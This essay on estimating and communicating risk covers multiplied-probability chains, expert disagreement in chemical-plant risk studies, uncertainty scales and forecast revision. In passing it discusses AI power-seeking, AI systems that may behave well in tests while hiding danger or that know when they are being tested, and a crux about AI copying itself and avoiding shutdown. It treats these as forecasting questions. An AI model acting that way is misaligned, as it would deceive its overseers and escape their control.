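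The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example comes from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and so about a 2% chance of surviving all six. Once Trump had survived four stages, the same method implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

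Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People don't revise their views enough when they imagine that the early steps have happened. They forget there may be other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone who wants a low final probability can get one by adding steps.

The mistake about early steps, like the one about the shared float, is to treat events as independent when they depend on a common factor. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be a strong campaigner, with a 90% chance of surviving each of six stages, or a weak one, with a 10% chance of surviving each. Before the race, the chance of surviving any given stage is 50%, and multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6%. The true chance of surviving all six is about 27%. A candidate who survives the first stage is probably a strong campaigner, so the chance of surviving the second is 82%,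 and for those who reach the fourth it is about 90%.

Carlsmith had already listed most of these dangers in his original report, and his percentages were conditional from the start. He also tried a version with three premises, which again came to about 5%, but this is weak support because he had deliberately made the two versions consistent. His better reply is that some claims do require many things to happen. Multiplying probabilities is the right way to assess a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A direct guess at the overall probability can hide these requirements. Where one factor drives several steps, he suggests making that factor a premise. For AI, he thought the most likely candidates were very fast progress and a general failure of governments and companies to cope.

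Soares also objected that Carlsmith had broken catastrophe into a chain of steps but treated survival as the remaining probability. Survival can be broken into steps too. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares was not offering those numbers as his own, and Carlsmith correctly answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. But the example shows how much the answer can depend on whether an author breaks catastrophe or survival into steps.

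In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends multiplying the probabilities of successive stages, after Yudkowsky mocked his estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, would work. Kaufman had used conditional probabilities and had wanted cryonics to succeed. He says businesses regularly estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage of buying, and that this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can measure each stage on thousands of customers, and nobody can do that for the fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument. Kaufman's stronger point is that Yudkowsky's two examples are too few to show whether splitting a claim usually helps or hurts.

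The objection shows that a product of guesses is fragile, but not what the right answer is. If Carlsmith's probability for every premise was ten points too low (five for the last, which can't exceed 100%), the total should have been about 13%, and if every one was ten points too high, it should have been 1.6%.

### Does a vivid chain seem likelier than it is?

But detail can also make a story seem more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the early 1980s that people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than one part of it. A story can't be more likely than one of its parts, because each added event can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged.

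*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this sort of criticism to writing on AI risk, including the scenario AI 2027. Each event in a good story seems to follow naturally from the last, but a different writer could make the opposite ending seem just as natural. A numerical model doesn't solve this problem if its maker is free to choose the inputs. The post notes that city politicians who want a railway produce one forecast of its costs and benefits, while their opponents produce another.

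A commenter replied that test results and measured trends in AI are evidence, even if weak evidence for the conclusions people draw from them. The commenter also argued that doing nothing is a decision too, made with the same poor information. Both replies are fair defenses of the measurements and the need to act, but neither makes a coherent story more probable.

Carlsmith shared some of this doubt. His argument struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future were usually wrong. He also warned that most of the people he talked to about AI risk were already worried about it.

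Writing down a probability for each step helps keep a vivid story from misleading the author. Multiplying those probabilities can also mislead, so it helps to estimate the total separately. When the two answers differ, as Garfinkel's did, the author can look for the step that caused the difference.

### Decades of biology in a few years

The same tests apply to optimists. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would allow biologists to make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He uses that term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. These copies would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and directing laboratory work.

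Amodei argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, which often give researchers a new way to measure or alter living things. A few people make a large share of these discoveries, often later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He therefore thinks far more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

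He names several limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and experiments take time. Some questions lack good data, and some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow people down, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of the other limits eventually.

The waiting time is a serious problem for his forecast. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, and researchers spend six of them waiting for experiments and trials. If AI reduced the other four years to nothing, the drug would still take six years, only about 1.7 times as fast. To go ten times as fast, researchers would also have to cut the waiting to one year. Amodei answers that AI could run many experiments in parallel and design better ones, and that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial. His answer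 is plausible for a drug that treats an infection that kills within weeks. But to show that a drug prevents dementia or lengthens life, researchers may have to wait for people to age, unless regulators accept an earlier sign of success.

The tenfold rise in discoveries also lacks evidence. His examples show that some discoveries came later than the tools allowed, but not how many came as soon as they could. He gives a number for the outcome but no probabilities for the steps leading to it. If a reader counted five steps (the AI arrives, discoveries speed up, laboratories keep pace, trials keep pace, doctors adopt the results) and gave each an 80% chance, given the steps before it, the whole prediction would have about a 33% chance of coming true.

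Both objections to Carlsmith's argument also apply here. An AI that could speed up discovery tenfold would probably also help with trials, so a sceptic who treated those steps as independent would get too low a probability. On the other hand, Amodei's description of a future without most cancers or infectious diseases, in which people might live twice as long, makes the prediction easier to picture but doesn't make any of the steps more likely.

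### A ransomware attack, step by step

Since 2025, several groups have tried to attach estimates to AI scenarios in a more systematic way. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the nonprofit SaferAI, built nine models of cyberattacks. One covers ransomware attacks on small firms. The attackers get in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, then steal and lock the firm's files, and demand money both to unlock them and to keep them private. The model calculates the expected damage per year as:

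number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 groups each attempt 50 attacks a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the total rises about fivefold, to $101 million. An analyst who considered only the higher success rate would predict $30 million and miss most of the increase.

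The chance of success comes from a further chain of steps, built from a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds, assuming the one before it has. They also assume a particular level of AI ability, measured by the hardest task the AI can solve on a benchmark of hacking problems. Assuming a particular level partly deals with the shared-float problem, since a more capable AI could help with many steps at once.

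Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts to estimate how AI would change the ransomware model. For each of about 50 estimates, the experts had to give a best guess, a low value, a high value and a degree of confidence, and then revise them after a discussion. A computer then drew random values from these ranges many times to get a spread of totals. In each run it took all the values from one expert, to avoid mixing one person's high guesses with another's low ones.

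The results suggested that the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that all four factors contributed. But the human experts worked on only the ransomware model. For the others, Murray and colleagues used AI models in place of experts, and one human checked their answers for implausible values. On the ransomware model, the AI models gave probabilities close to the humans' but much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, so the humans' estimates of the added risk were sometimes more than ten times as high. The human estimates had problems too, such as one with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree.

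Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask for less precision. Their framework covers a much wider range of harms, from an AI system's abilities through to its effects on society. Assessors put likelihood and severity into broad bands, such as factors of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Engineers can work out how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its transformers and breakers, but an AI model has no such parts, and it may fail in ways that nobody included in the tree. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, similarly thought that event trees might be too simple on their own for catastrophes that also depend on politics and economics.

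The framework still involves guesswork. Its web page, which opens with the heading *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, ends with a list of the framework's limitations: the probabilities are subjective, the ready-made categories may narrow assessors' thinking, and the method may miss risks nobody foresaw.

### Denying, measuring or blocking a step

A mechanism differs from a story in that someone can dispute, measure or block each of its steps. At the fuel depot, a critic can dispute that the alarm and the valve are independent, an engineer can measure how often the float sticks, and the owner can fit a second float.

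Carlsmith's argument does fairly well on this test. The superforecasters denied his fifth premise and said how strongly they disagreed. If AI systems did $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, people would notice, and might still have time to act before the fifth premise came true. A law that required stricter testing before deployment could prevent the fourth from coming true. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own narrower claims to his premises. Researchers can test one of these claims, that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. His third premise is the hardest to check, because he gives no scale for "much harder".

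Parts of Amodei's chain can also be tested, although he didn't set it out as a list. Researchers could count the new laboratory methods that AI systems invent each year and measure how long drugs spend in trials. If discoveries sped up tenfold while trials took as long as before, his critics would know that the chain had failed at the trials.

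## What should a claim say about its own uncertainty?

An engineer who estimates that an ammonia tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting this year might have counted the failures of thousands of similar tanks, or might have guessed. The number looks the same either way, so someone deciding whether to build a school nearby also needs to know how far off the estimate could be, and why.

### Six sources of uncertainty

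Risk analysts usually start by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, such as which way the wind will blow when a pipe bursts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so research can reduce it. The boundary depends on who is assessing the risk. The wind on the day of a future accident is a matter of chance to a town planner, but a fire crew at the scene can measure it.

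In their checklist for the Society for Risk Analysis, Lathrop and colleagues divide uncertainty further, into six sources. Only chance is aleatory.

| Source | Example at an ammonia store | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The wind on the day of a leak | Give the odds of each wind direction |
| Thin data | Few recorded failures of this type of tank | Look for more records |
| Expert judgement | A guess at how often drivers pull away with the hose attached | Give the expert's range as well as the best guess |
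| Expert disagreement | Two engineers who trust different failure records | Report both answers |
| Choice of model | Formulas that disagree about how the gas spreads | Compare them with field trials |
| Missing scenarios | A fire that starts in the factory next door | Ask outsiders to look for more, and leave a safety margin |

For most of these sources, the checklist covers whether the analyst has described the uncertainty in terms that decision makers can understand and shown how it affects the result. For scenarios, it also covers whether analysts searched widely, for instance with a red team, and tested how parts of the system interact. Analysts then have to combine the uncertainty from all six sources and explain what the total means for the decision. Lathrop and colleagues particularly object to unsupported precision and to error bars without a stated confidence level.

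An assumption can also hide uncertainty. Lathrop and colleagues describe a major model whose makers left out a limit on a critical resource to save a lot of work. This omission significantly distorted the model's ranking of threats, and nobody made that clear to the people who used it.

### Which uncertainty matters most?

A long list of uncertainties doesn't help much unless the reader knows which ones could change the answer. Analysts identify these with sensitivity analysis, in which they vary the inputs and see how much the result changes.

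Suppose a plant has f ammonia leaks a year, and its operators take t minutes to stop each one. A 20-minute leak harms four people, and the number harmed grows with the square of the time because the cloud spreads over a larger area. The expected number of people harmed per year is:

H = f × 4 × (t/20)²

The analyst's best guess is one leak every 100 years and 20 minutes to stop it, but neither figure is certain.

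| Leaks | Stopped in 10 minutes | Stopped in 20 minutes | Stopped in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 200 years | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| One in 100 years | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| One in 50 years | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

If the legal limit is 0.1 people a year and the operators take 20 minutes, the plant stays within the limit even if the leak rate is half or double what's expected. But at the expected leak rate, the plant breaks the limit if they take longer than about 32 minutes. So the owner would learn more from a few surprise drills than from years of extra leak records. Changing one input at a time can miss dangerous combinations, though. If leaks are twice as common as expected, the plant breaks the limit after about 22 minutes, only two more than the analyst assumed.

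*Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes how experts from nine countries reviewed a risk analysis of a food factory that used sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas. The reviewers paid little attention to the assumption that staff would need 20 minutes to respond to a leak. When the organisers tried longer times, the final risk was much more sensitive to this assumption than to other inputs.

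### Several teams analyse the same plant

One analyst can't easily tell how much of a result comes from the plant and how much from the analyst. European researchers investigated this by having several teams analyse the same plant. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the first exercise was meant to measure the uncertainties and find their origin. Eleven teams took part between 1988 and 1990. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) explain in *ASSURANCE* that the teams' results differed enormously, but the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail.

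*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results of the second exercise, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven experienced teams visited an ammonia store, received the same documents and questioned the staff. Six of them then estimated how often each accident in the same set would happen. For a break between a truck and the arm that unloads it, the estimates ranged from once in 270 years to once in nearly seven million years, a 25,000-fold difference. Rae and colleagues, who reviewed all three European exercises, put the widest gap at a million-fold and found that gaps of more than a thousandfold were common.

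Many of the differences came mostly from the teams' assumptions, not from how ammonia or steel behaves. For one pipe, the estimates differed 20,000-fold. One team assumed it was 10 metres long and others 900 metres, and their assumptions about its use ranged from 20 hours a year to all the time. When the organisers told everyone to assume 10 metres and 8,000 hours a year, the gap shrank to about sixfold. The 20,000-fold figure exaggerates the problem, because analysts would normally ask the owner about the pipe.

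Shared assumptions helped much less with the truck, where the estimates still differed 14,000-fold. The most pessimistic team had split the accident into four causes, including a truck that moves by accident and a badly connected joint. It found data for only one and guessed the other three, and its estimate depended mostly on those guesses. Lauridsen and colleagues treat this team as an outlier, and without it the gap would be 40-fold. But its estimate may have been closer to the truth, since a team that leaves out a cause will get a lower number. With shared assumptions, the gap was still about 600-fold for a break in a ship's unloading arm, and it grew from about 150-fold to about 3,100-fold for a burst truck tank.

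The teams also disagreed about the consequences, partly because they interpreted terms differently. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the largest tank to mean that everything inside escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof would fail. If a ship's tank burst, a concentration that would kill 1% of people could reach 65 metres or 10 kilometres in a light wind, depending on the team. The science was also weak here, because nobody had a good estimate of how much ammonia would evaporate from the water.

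Lauridsen and colleagues attribute most of the spread in frequencies to "operational" uncertainty, the effect of analysts' own choices. An analyst working alone will probably underestimate this effect. In an earlier exercise they mention, each team's stated error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' best guesses. Reviewers of the 1975 American reactor safety study similarly concluded that it had greatly understated its error bounds.

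The six teams largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. The seventh team counted how many separate things had to go wrong for each accident instead of estimating frequencies. The others had ranked a burst truck tank last, but the seventh team put it among the most likely accidents. It also put a break in the ship's unloading arm, which four of the six had ranked first, among the least likely. A ranking can therefore be more reliable than the numbers behind it, but only among people who use similar methods.

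The disagreement mattered more for some decisions than others. A planner who wanted to keep homes out of the area where a burst pressurised tank could kill would have set the boundary at 570 metres using one team's figures and 3,800 metres using another's. But the average distance at which a resident's yearly risk of death fell to one in a million varied only from 820 to 1,676 metres among the five teams with comparable results. On that measure, all five would have opposed new homes at 500 metres and most likely accepted them at 3 kilometres.

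In the third exercise, the review of the food factory, ten reviewers checked an existing analysis instead of making their own. Fabbri and colleagues found that opinions varied no less than before, although working from the same analysis might have been expected to bring the reviewers closer together. For the worst accident, a burst rail tank full of sulphur dioxide, the reviewers preferred a frequency about 100 times the original. The consultant who had supplied the original figures objected that some of the reviewers' values were unrealistic and probably had no data behind them.

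Rae and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis can't give an accurate total risk, because a method can't be accurate if competent people get very different answers from it. Agreement wouldn't have proved accuracy either, since all the teams could have made the same mistake. They still think a good analysis probably helps engineers design safer plants, but they note that nobody has properly tested this.

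### Forty years without an accident

Nobody can settle such disputes by waiting to see who was right. Suppose one analyst thinks a plant will have a serious accident once in 1,000 years, and another thinks once in a million. The plant then runs for 40 years without one. The probability of this is:

- 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.961 if the first analyst is right
- 0.999999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.99996 if the second is right

Dividing the second by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. A reader who first thought the two analysts equally likely to be right should now give the second a 51% chance of being right. It would take about 3,000 quiet years to make the evidence 20 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. On their own, 40 quiet years rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 1 in 14 per year.

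An accident would be much more informative, because at least one in 40 years is about 980 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Experience can therefore quickly discredit a claim that something is extremely safe, but it can hardly ever confirm one.

Analysts can partly solve this problem by pooling data from similar plants. Seventy-five plants provide 3,000 years of experience in 40 years, if they are alike enough to count together. Analysts can also study more frequent events, such as precursors, in which some of the steps towards an accident occur, and near misses, in which almost all of them do.

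The pump at the fuel depot described earlier fails to stop about once in ten years, so 100 such depots would have about 100 pump failures in a decade. If the alarm and the valve fail independently, there is about a 10% chance that both will fail during at least one of those pump failures. If they share a float that sometimes sticks, the chance is about 65%. A single spill would therefore be a strong hint that they share a weakness, even if the petrol never caught fire.

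Engineers can also test parts of the system, for example by opening and closing a valve thousands of times, or by releasing gas in a desert and measuring where it goes. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* describes an exercise, run from 2021 to 2024, in which 21 groups compared their models of ammonia clouds with measurements from two older sets of field trials. But a good model of the cloud doesn't show how often a pipe will burst. Rae and colleagues found only a few studies that compared estimates with outcomes, and these dealt with fairly frequent events, usually in one part of a larger system.

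People can also misread near misses, as NASA's officials did with the shuttle's eroded seals. A plant with more reported near misses than its neighbour may be more dangerous, or its staff may just be more honest about reporting them.

### Confidence is different from likelihood

A probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. One person has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads. Another has just picked up a coin that may be biased, but doesn't know which way. Both give heads a 50% chance. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the first person should barely change the estimate, while the second, who thought every degree of bias equally likely, should raise it to about 92%.

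The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of 66–100%, "very likely" means 90–100% and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0–1%. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, with no numbers attached. Authors choose a level by considering how good the evidence is and how well the different lines of evidence agree.

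In 2021, the IPCC estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 2°C to 5°C. It called this range "very likely", with high confidence in the lower end and only medium confidence in the upper end. Readers could see from this that new research was more likely to move the upper end. But people can easily confuse the likelihood and confidence scales, because "high confidence" sounds like another way of saying "very likely".

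The closest equivalent for AI is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts advised on it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe the strength of the evidence in words. They call it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity weaknesses. For risks from abilities that AI may gain later, they say it comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

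The *International AI Safety Reports* also describe what experts disagree about, which is more useful than a general remark that opinions differ. For instance, some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. The first edition (2025) noted that some experts thought severe risks were decades away and others thought they could arrive within a few years. This shows the range of views, but a reader would also want to know how many experts held each one.

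For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They hoped these would give policymakers a more specific picture of what might happen.

### When is a caveat worth anything?

Some of their wording is still hard to prove wrong. In their summary, they call it plausible that by 2030 AI progress could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, which covers almost every possibility. The forecast is still useful because they name possible causes that readers can watch for, such as shortages of data or energy that would slow progress, or AI that speeds up AI research. But they give no probabilities, so readers can't tell from it which future to prepare for first.

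A forecaster who gives a wide enough range will always be right, so a fair score has to penalize width as well as error. For a 90% range, one standard score adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower is better. Suppose one analyst predicts that a product will have 10 to 20 million users, another predicts 1 to 100 million, and the true figure is 22 million. Counting in millions, the first analyst scores 10 + (20 × 2) = 50, which is better than the second analyst's 99, even though only the second range contains the true figure. Forecasters can expect the best average score under this rule if they give a range that they believe the outcome has a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of falling above.

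A claim's stated uncertainty has to change either its range or its advice. Most caveats are never scored, but readers can test one more simply by deleting it and seeing whether anything else in the text would need to change. If a company predicts sales of exactly $4.2 billion and adds that "actual results may vary", deleting the caveat would not change the forecast. A planner who writes that the danger zone could extend 570 or 3,800 metres, and therefore recommends a site 5 kilometres away, has used the uncertainty to choose the site.

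Rae and colleagues give a stricter version for safety targets. Suppose an aircraft system may have no more than one dangerous fault per million flight hours, and an analyst estimates 0.8. That estimate shows that the system meets the target only if the true rate is no more than 0.2 higher. After the ammonia exercises, believing that would take very good evidence. The honest advice might be to add a backup system, which would keep the aircraft safe even if the true rate were several times the estimate. Lathrop and colleagues similarly want analysts to compare options that depend on one answer being right with options that work reasonably well whatever the answer is.

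However, dismissing every warning that lacks a precise probability would mean dismissing some that deserve attention. The first people to notice a danger often have very little data, and those who want to carry on can use this against them. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, argued that cold weather would make the seals more dangerous. He later told the Rogers Commission that when managers asked him to quantify his concern, he could not, and knew only that conditions were moving "away from goodness".

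But Boisjoly didn't need a precise probability. If a delay does harm C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth delaying whenever the probability of that loss is greater than C/L. If losing the shuttle and its crew was 200 times as bad as waiting for warmer weather, the threshold was 0.5%. He only had to show that the risk was probably above 0.5%, and the managers should have had to show that it wasn't. A warning can also give a direction, a rough range or a comparison with an earlier case, as long as the speaker says how weak the evidence is.

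In 2021 the IPCC projected a likely sea level rise of about 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 if emissions stayed very high. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets collapse. Someone building a beach café can reasonably ignore the higher figure, but someone building a nuclear power station on the same coast should plan for it.

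A threshold is less helpful when the possible loss is so large that almost any probability would justify action. This is one reason some critics consider estimates of human extinction risk unusable in policy.

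## How can readers tell whether a forecaster revises honestly?

A forecaster who admits to being unsure should change the estimate as evidence comes in. But readers usually see only the new estimate and an explanation written after the event, and a clever person can fit almost any event to almost any theory. Scientists face the same problem with experiments, and their main remedy is pre-registration, which means publishing a plan before the experiment begins. The plan can include the prediction, how they will test it, and what they will conclude from each possible result. Anyone can then compare the finished paper with the plan.

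### Choosing the outcome after the trial

A trial of a heart drug can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and the width of an artery. If the drug does nothing, the usual statistical test still gives a false positive about 5% of the time. Half of these favour the drug, so each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. If the researchers measure 20 independent outcomes and can choose their headline afterwards, they have a 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, chance of finding a benefit to report. Real outcomes overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat. Registration removes the choice by requiring researchers to name the primary outcome, the one used to judge whether the drug worked, in advance.

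*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, but all 25 of the later ones were. Of the earlier trials, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two (8%) of the later ones.

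The best reason to credit registration is the trials' results on other outcomes. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure that they had not named as primary. If they had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they might have reported almost half of these trials as successes, not far below the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier papers never specified a primary outcome.

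Kaplan and Irvin also looked for other explanations for the drop. The share of trials that used a placebo barely changed (60% before, 64% after), so the later trials were not a harder test because they compared the drugs with good existing treatments. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves less for a new drug to add, and the institute had become more directly involved in running the trials. Registration went from none of the trials to all of them at the same time, so nobody can separate its effect from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not say that registration caused the drop.

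Studies in other fields suggest that the heart trials are an extreme case. In cancer research, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials favoured the new drug as often as unregistered ones, perhaps because researchers were quicker to register the trials they expected to go well. *Preregistration in practice* found no fewer positive results among pre-registered psychology studies than among others, although the pre-registered studies had larger samples and their researchers had more often calculated the sample size they needed in advance. A pre-registered plan also does little good if nobody compares it with the published paper.

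### How far should one result move an estimate?

Suppose a doctor thinks a new drug has a 10% chance of working. A trial has an 80% chance of showing a benefit if the drug works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The 40% is the rate for researchers who can choose among 20 outcomes. If the trial shows a benefit, how likely should the doctor now think it is that the drug works?

Of 1,000 drugs like this one, 100 would work and 900 wouldn't. Trials would show a benefit for 80 of the working drugs and 360 of the useless ones. If the trial shows a benefit, the drug is one of these 440, of which 80 work, so the doctor's estimate should rise from 10% to about 18%. If the trial shows no benefit, the drug is one of the other 560, of which 20 work, so the estimate should fall to about 3.6%.

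If the researchers had named a single outcome in advance, a useless drug would have had only a 2.5% chance of passing, so the same positive result would have been much stronger evidence that the drug worked.

| | Researchers choose among 20 outcomes | Researchers name one outcome in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a benefit if the drug works | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a benefit if it does not | 40% | 2.5% |
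| Estimate after a benefit | 18% | 78% |
| Estimate after no benefit | 3.6% | 2.2% |

Before the trial, the doctor has a 44% chance of ending up at 18% and a 56% chance of ending up at 3.6%. The average is:

0.44 × 18.2% + 0.56 × 3.6% ≈ 10%

This is the estimate the doctor started with, and it always works out that way. For any claim H and any evidence E that might or might not appear:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

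A forecaster's first estimate should be the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, so the later estimates can't both be higher than the first. If seeing the evidence would raise someone's confidence, failing to see it has to lower it. Someone who treats every outcome as confirming their claim is therefore not updating. A critic might take an AI system's bad behaviour in a test as proof of danger, and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. A founder might take strong sales as proof of demand, and weak sales as proof of an untapped market. The critic may fairly argue that a dangerous system would usually behave well in tests, so good behaviour means little. But if bad behaviour counts as evidence of danger, good behaviour has to count at least slightly against it.

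An honest forecaster's upward and downward revisions needn't be the same size. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance should expect, once the outcome is known, to have moved up ten points nine times out of ten and down 90 points one time out of ten. Several small revisions in one direction are therefore weak evidence of bias.

### "It almost happened"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments later identified the superforecasters, studied how experts respond to being wrong. In work published in 1998 and 1999, he asked specialists in world politics for predictions and went back to them once the outcomes were clear. Most of those who had been wrong had hardly changed their views.

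Many experts said they had been almost right. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years, and they pointed out that a coup by hardliners had nearly succeeded in 1991. Others had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or become harsher, and said it would have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Experts also argued that only their timing was off and that the event they had predicted was still coming.

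Tetlock found that the more confident experts had been in a prediction, the more likely they were to defend it with these excuses after it failed. Those who relied heavily on the excuses tended to keep their confidence, while those who didn't tended to lower it. The excuses were also most common among people who scored high on a test of "need for closure", meaning that they liked to settle on an explanation quickly and stick to it.

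Tetlock was careful not to call all this bias, because any of the excuses might be true. The coup, for instance, could have succeeded. But experts were readier to accept that history had almost gone another way when this rescued their theory than when it threatened it. Some believed that states always join forces against any country that grows too strong, so Hitler was bound to lose. When Tetlock suggested that Germany could have won the Battle of Britain by continuing to bomb airfields and radar stations, these experts were more sceptical than their colleagues. When a pundit says a failed prediction almost came true, a reader can check whether the pundit also says that any successful ones almost failed.

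Whole political camps can treat a failed forecast as vindication. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that American liberals in the 1980s feared that President Reagan would drive the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Neither side expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Afterwards almost everyone felt vindicated, and conservatives said that American pressure had forced the change.

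Some of these excuses are fair if the forecaster allowed for them in advance. Someone who gave an event a 20% chance by 2025 and a 60% chance by 2030 can fairly say in 2026 that it may still happen, but a forecaster who said only that it would happen by 2025 should count the forecast as wrong.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get two groups to say beforehand what would change their minds about AI. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, usually with a neutral moderator, to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence should change their minds.

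For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and in an earlier tournament all 11 had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The concerned participants were specialists, found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and met one-to-one with someone from the other side every two weeks.

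The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

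The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change people's estimates for 2100. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on the best four. For each question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and what they would believe about catastrophe if it was.

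The researchers ranked the questions by how much the answer should change people's estimates on average. A question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen ranks low, because the likely answer changes almost nothing. Their example of a fairly good question involves a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks a yes is 20% likely. A yes would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.4% and a no would lower it to 0.4%, which average to 1% when weighted by their probabilities.

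The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them more. Concerned participants said years of progress without one would reassure them. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

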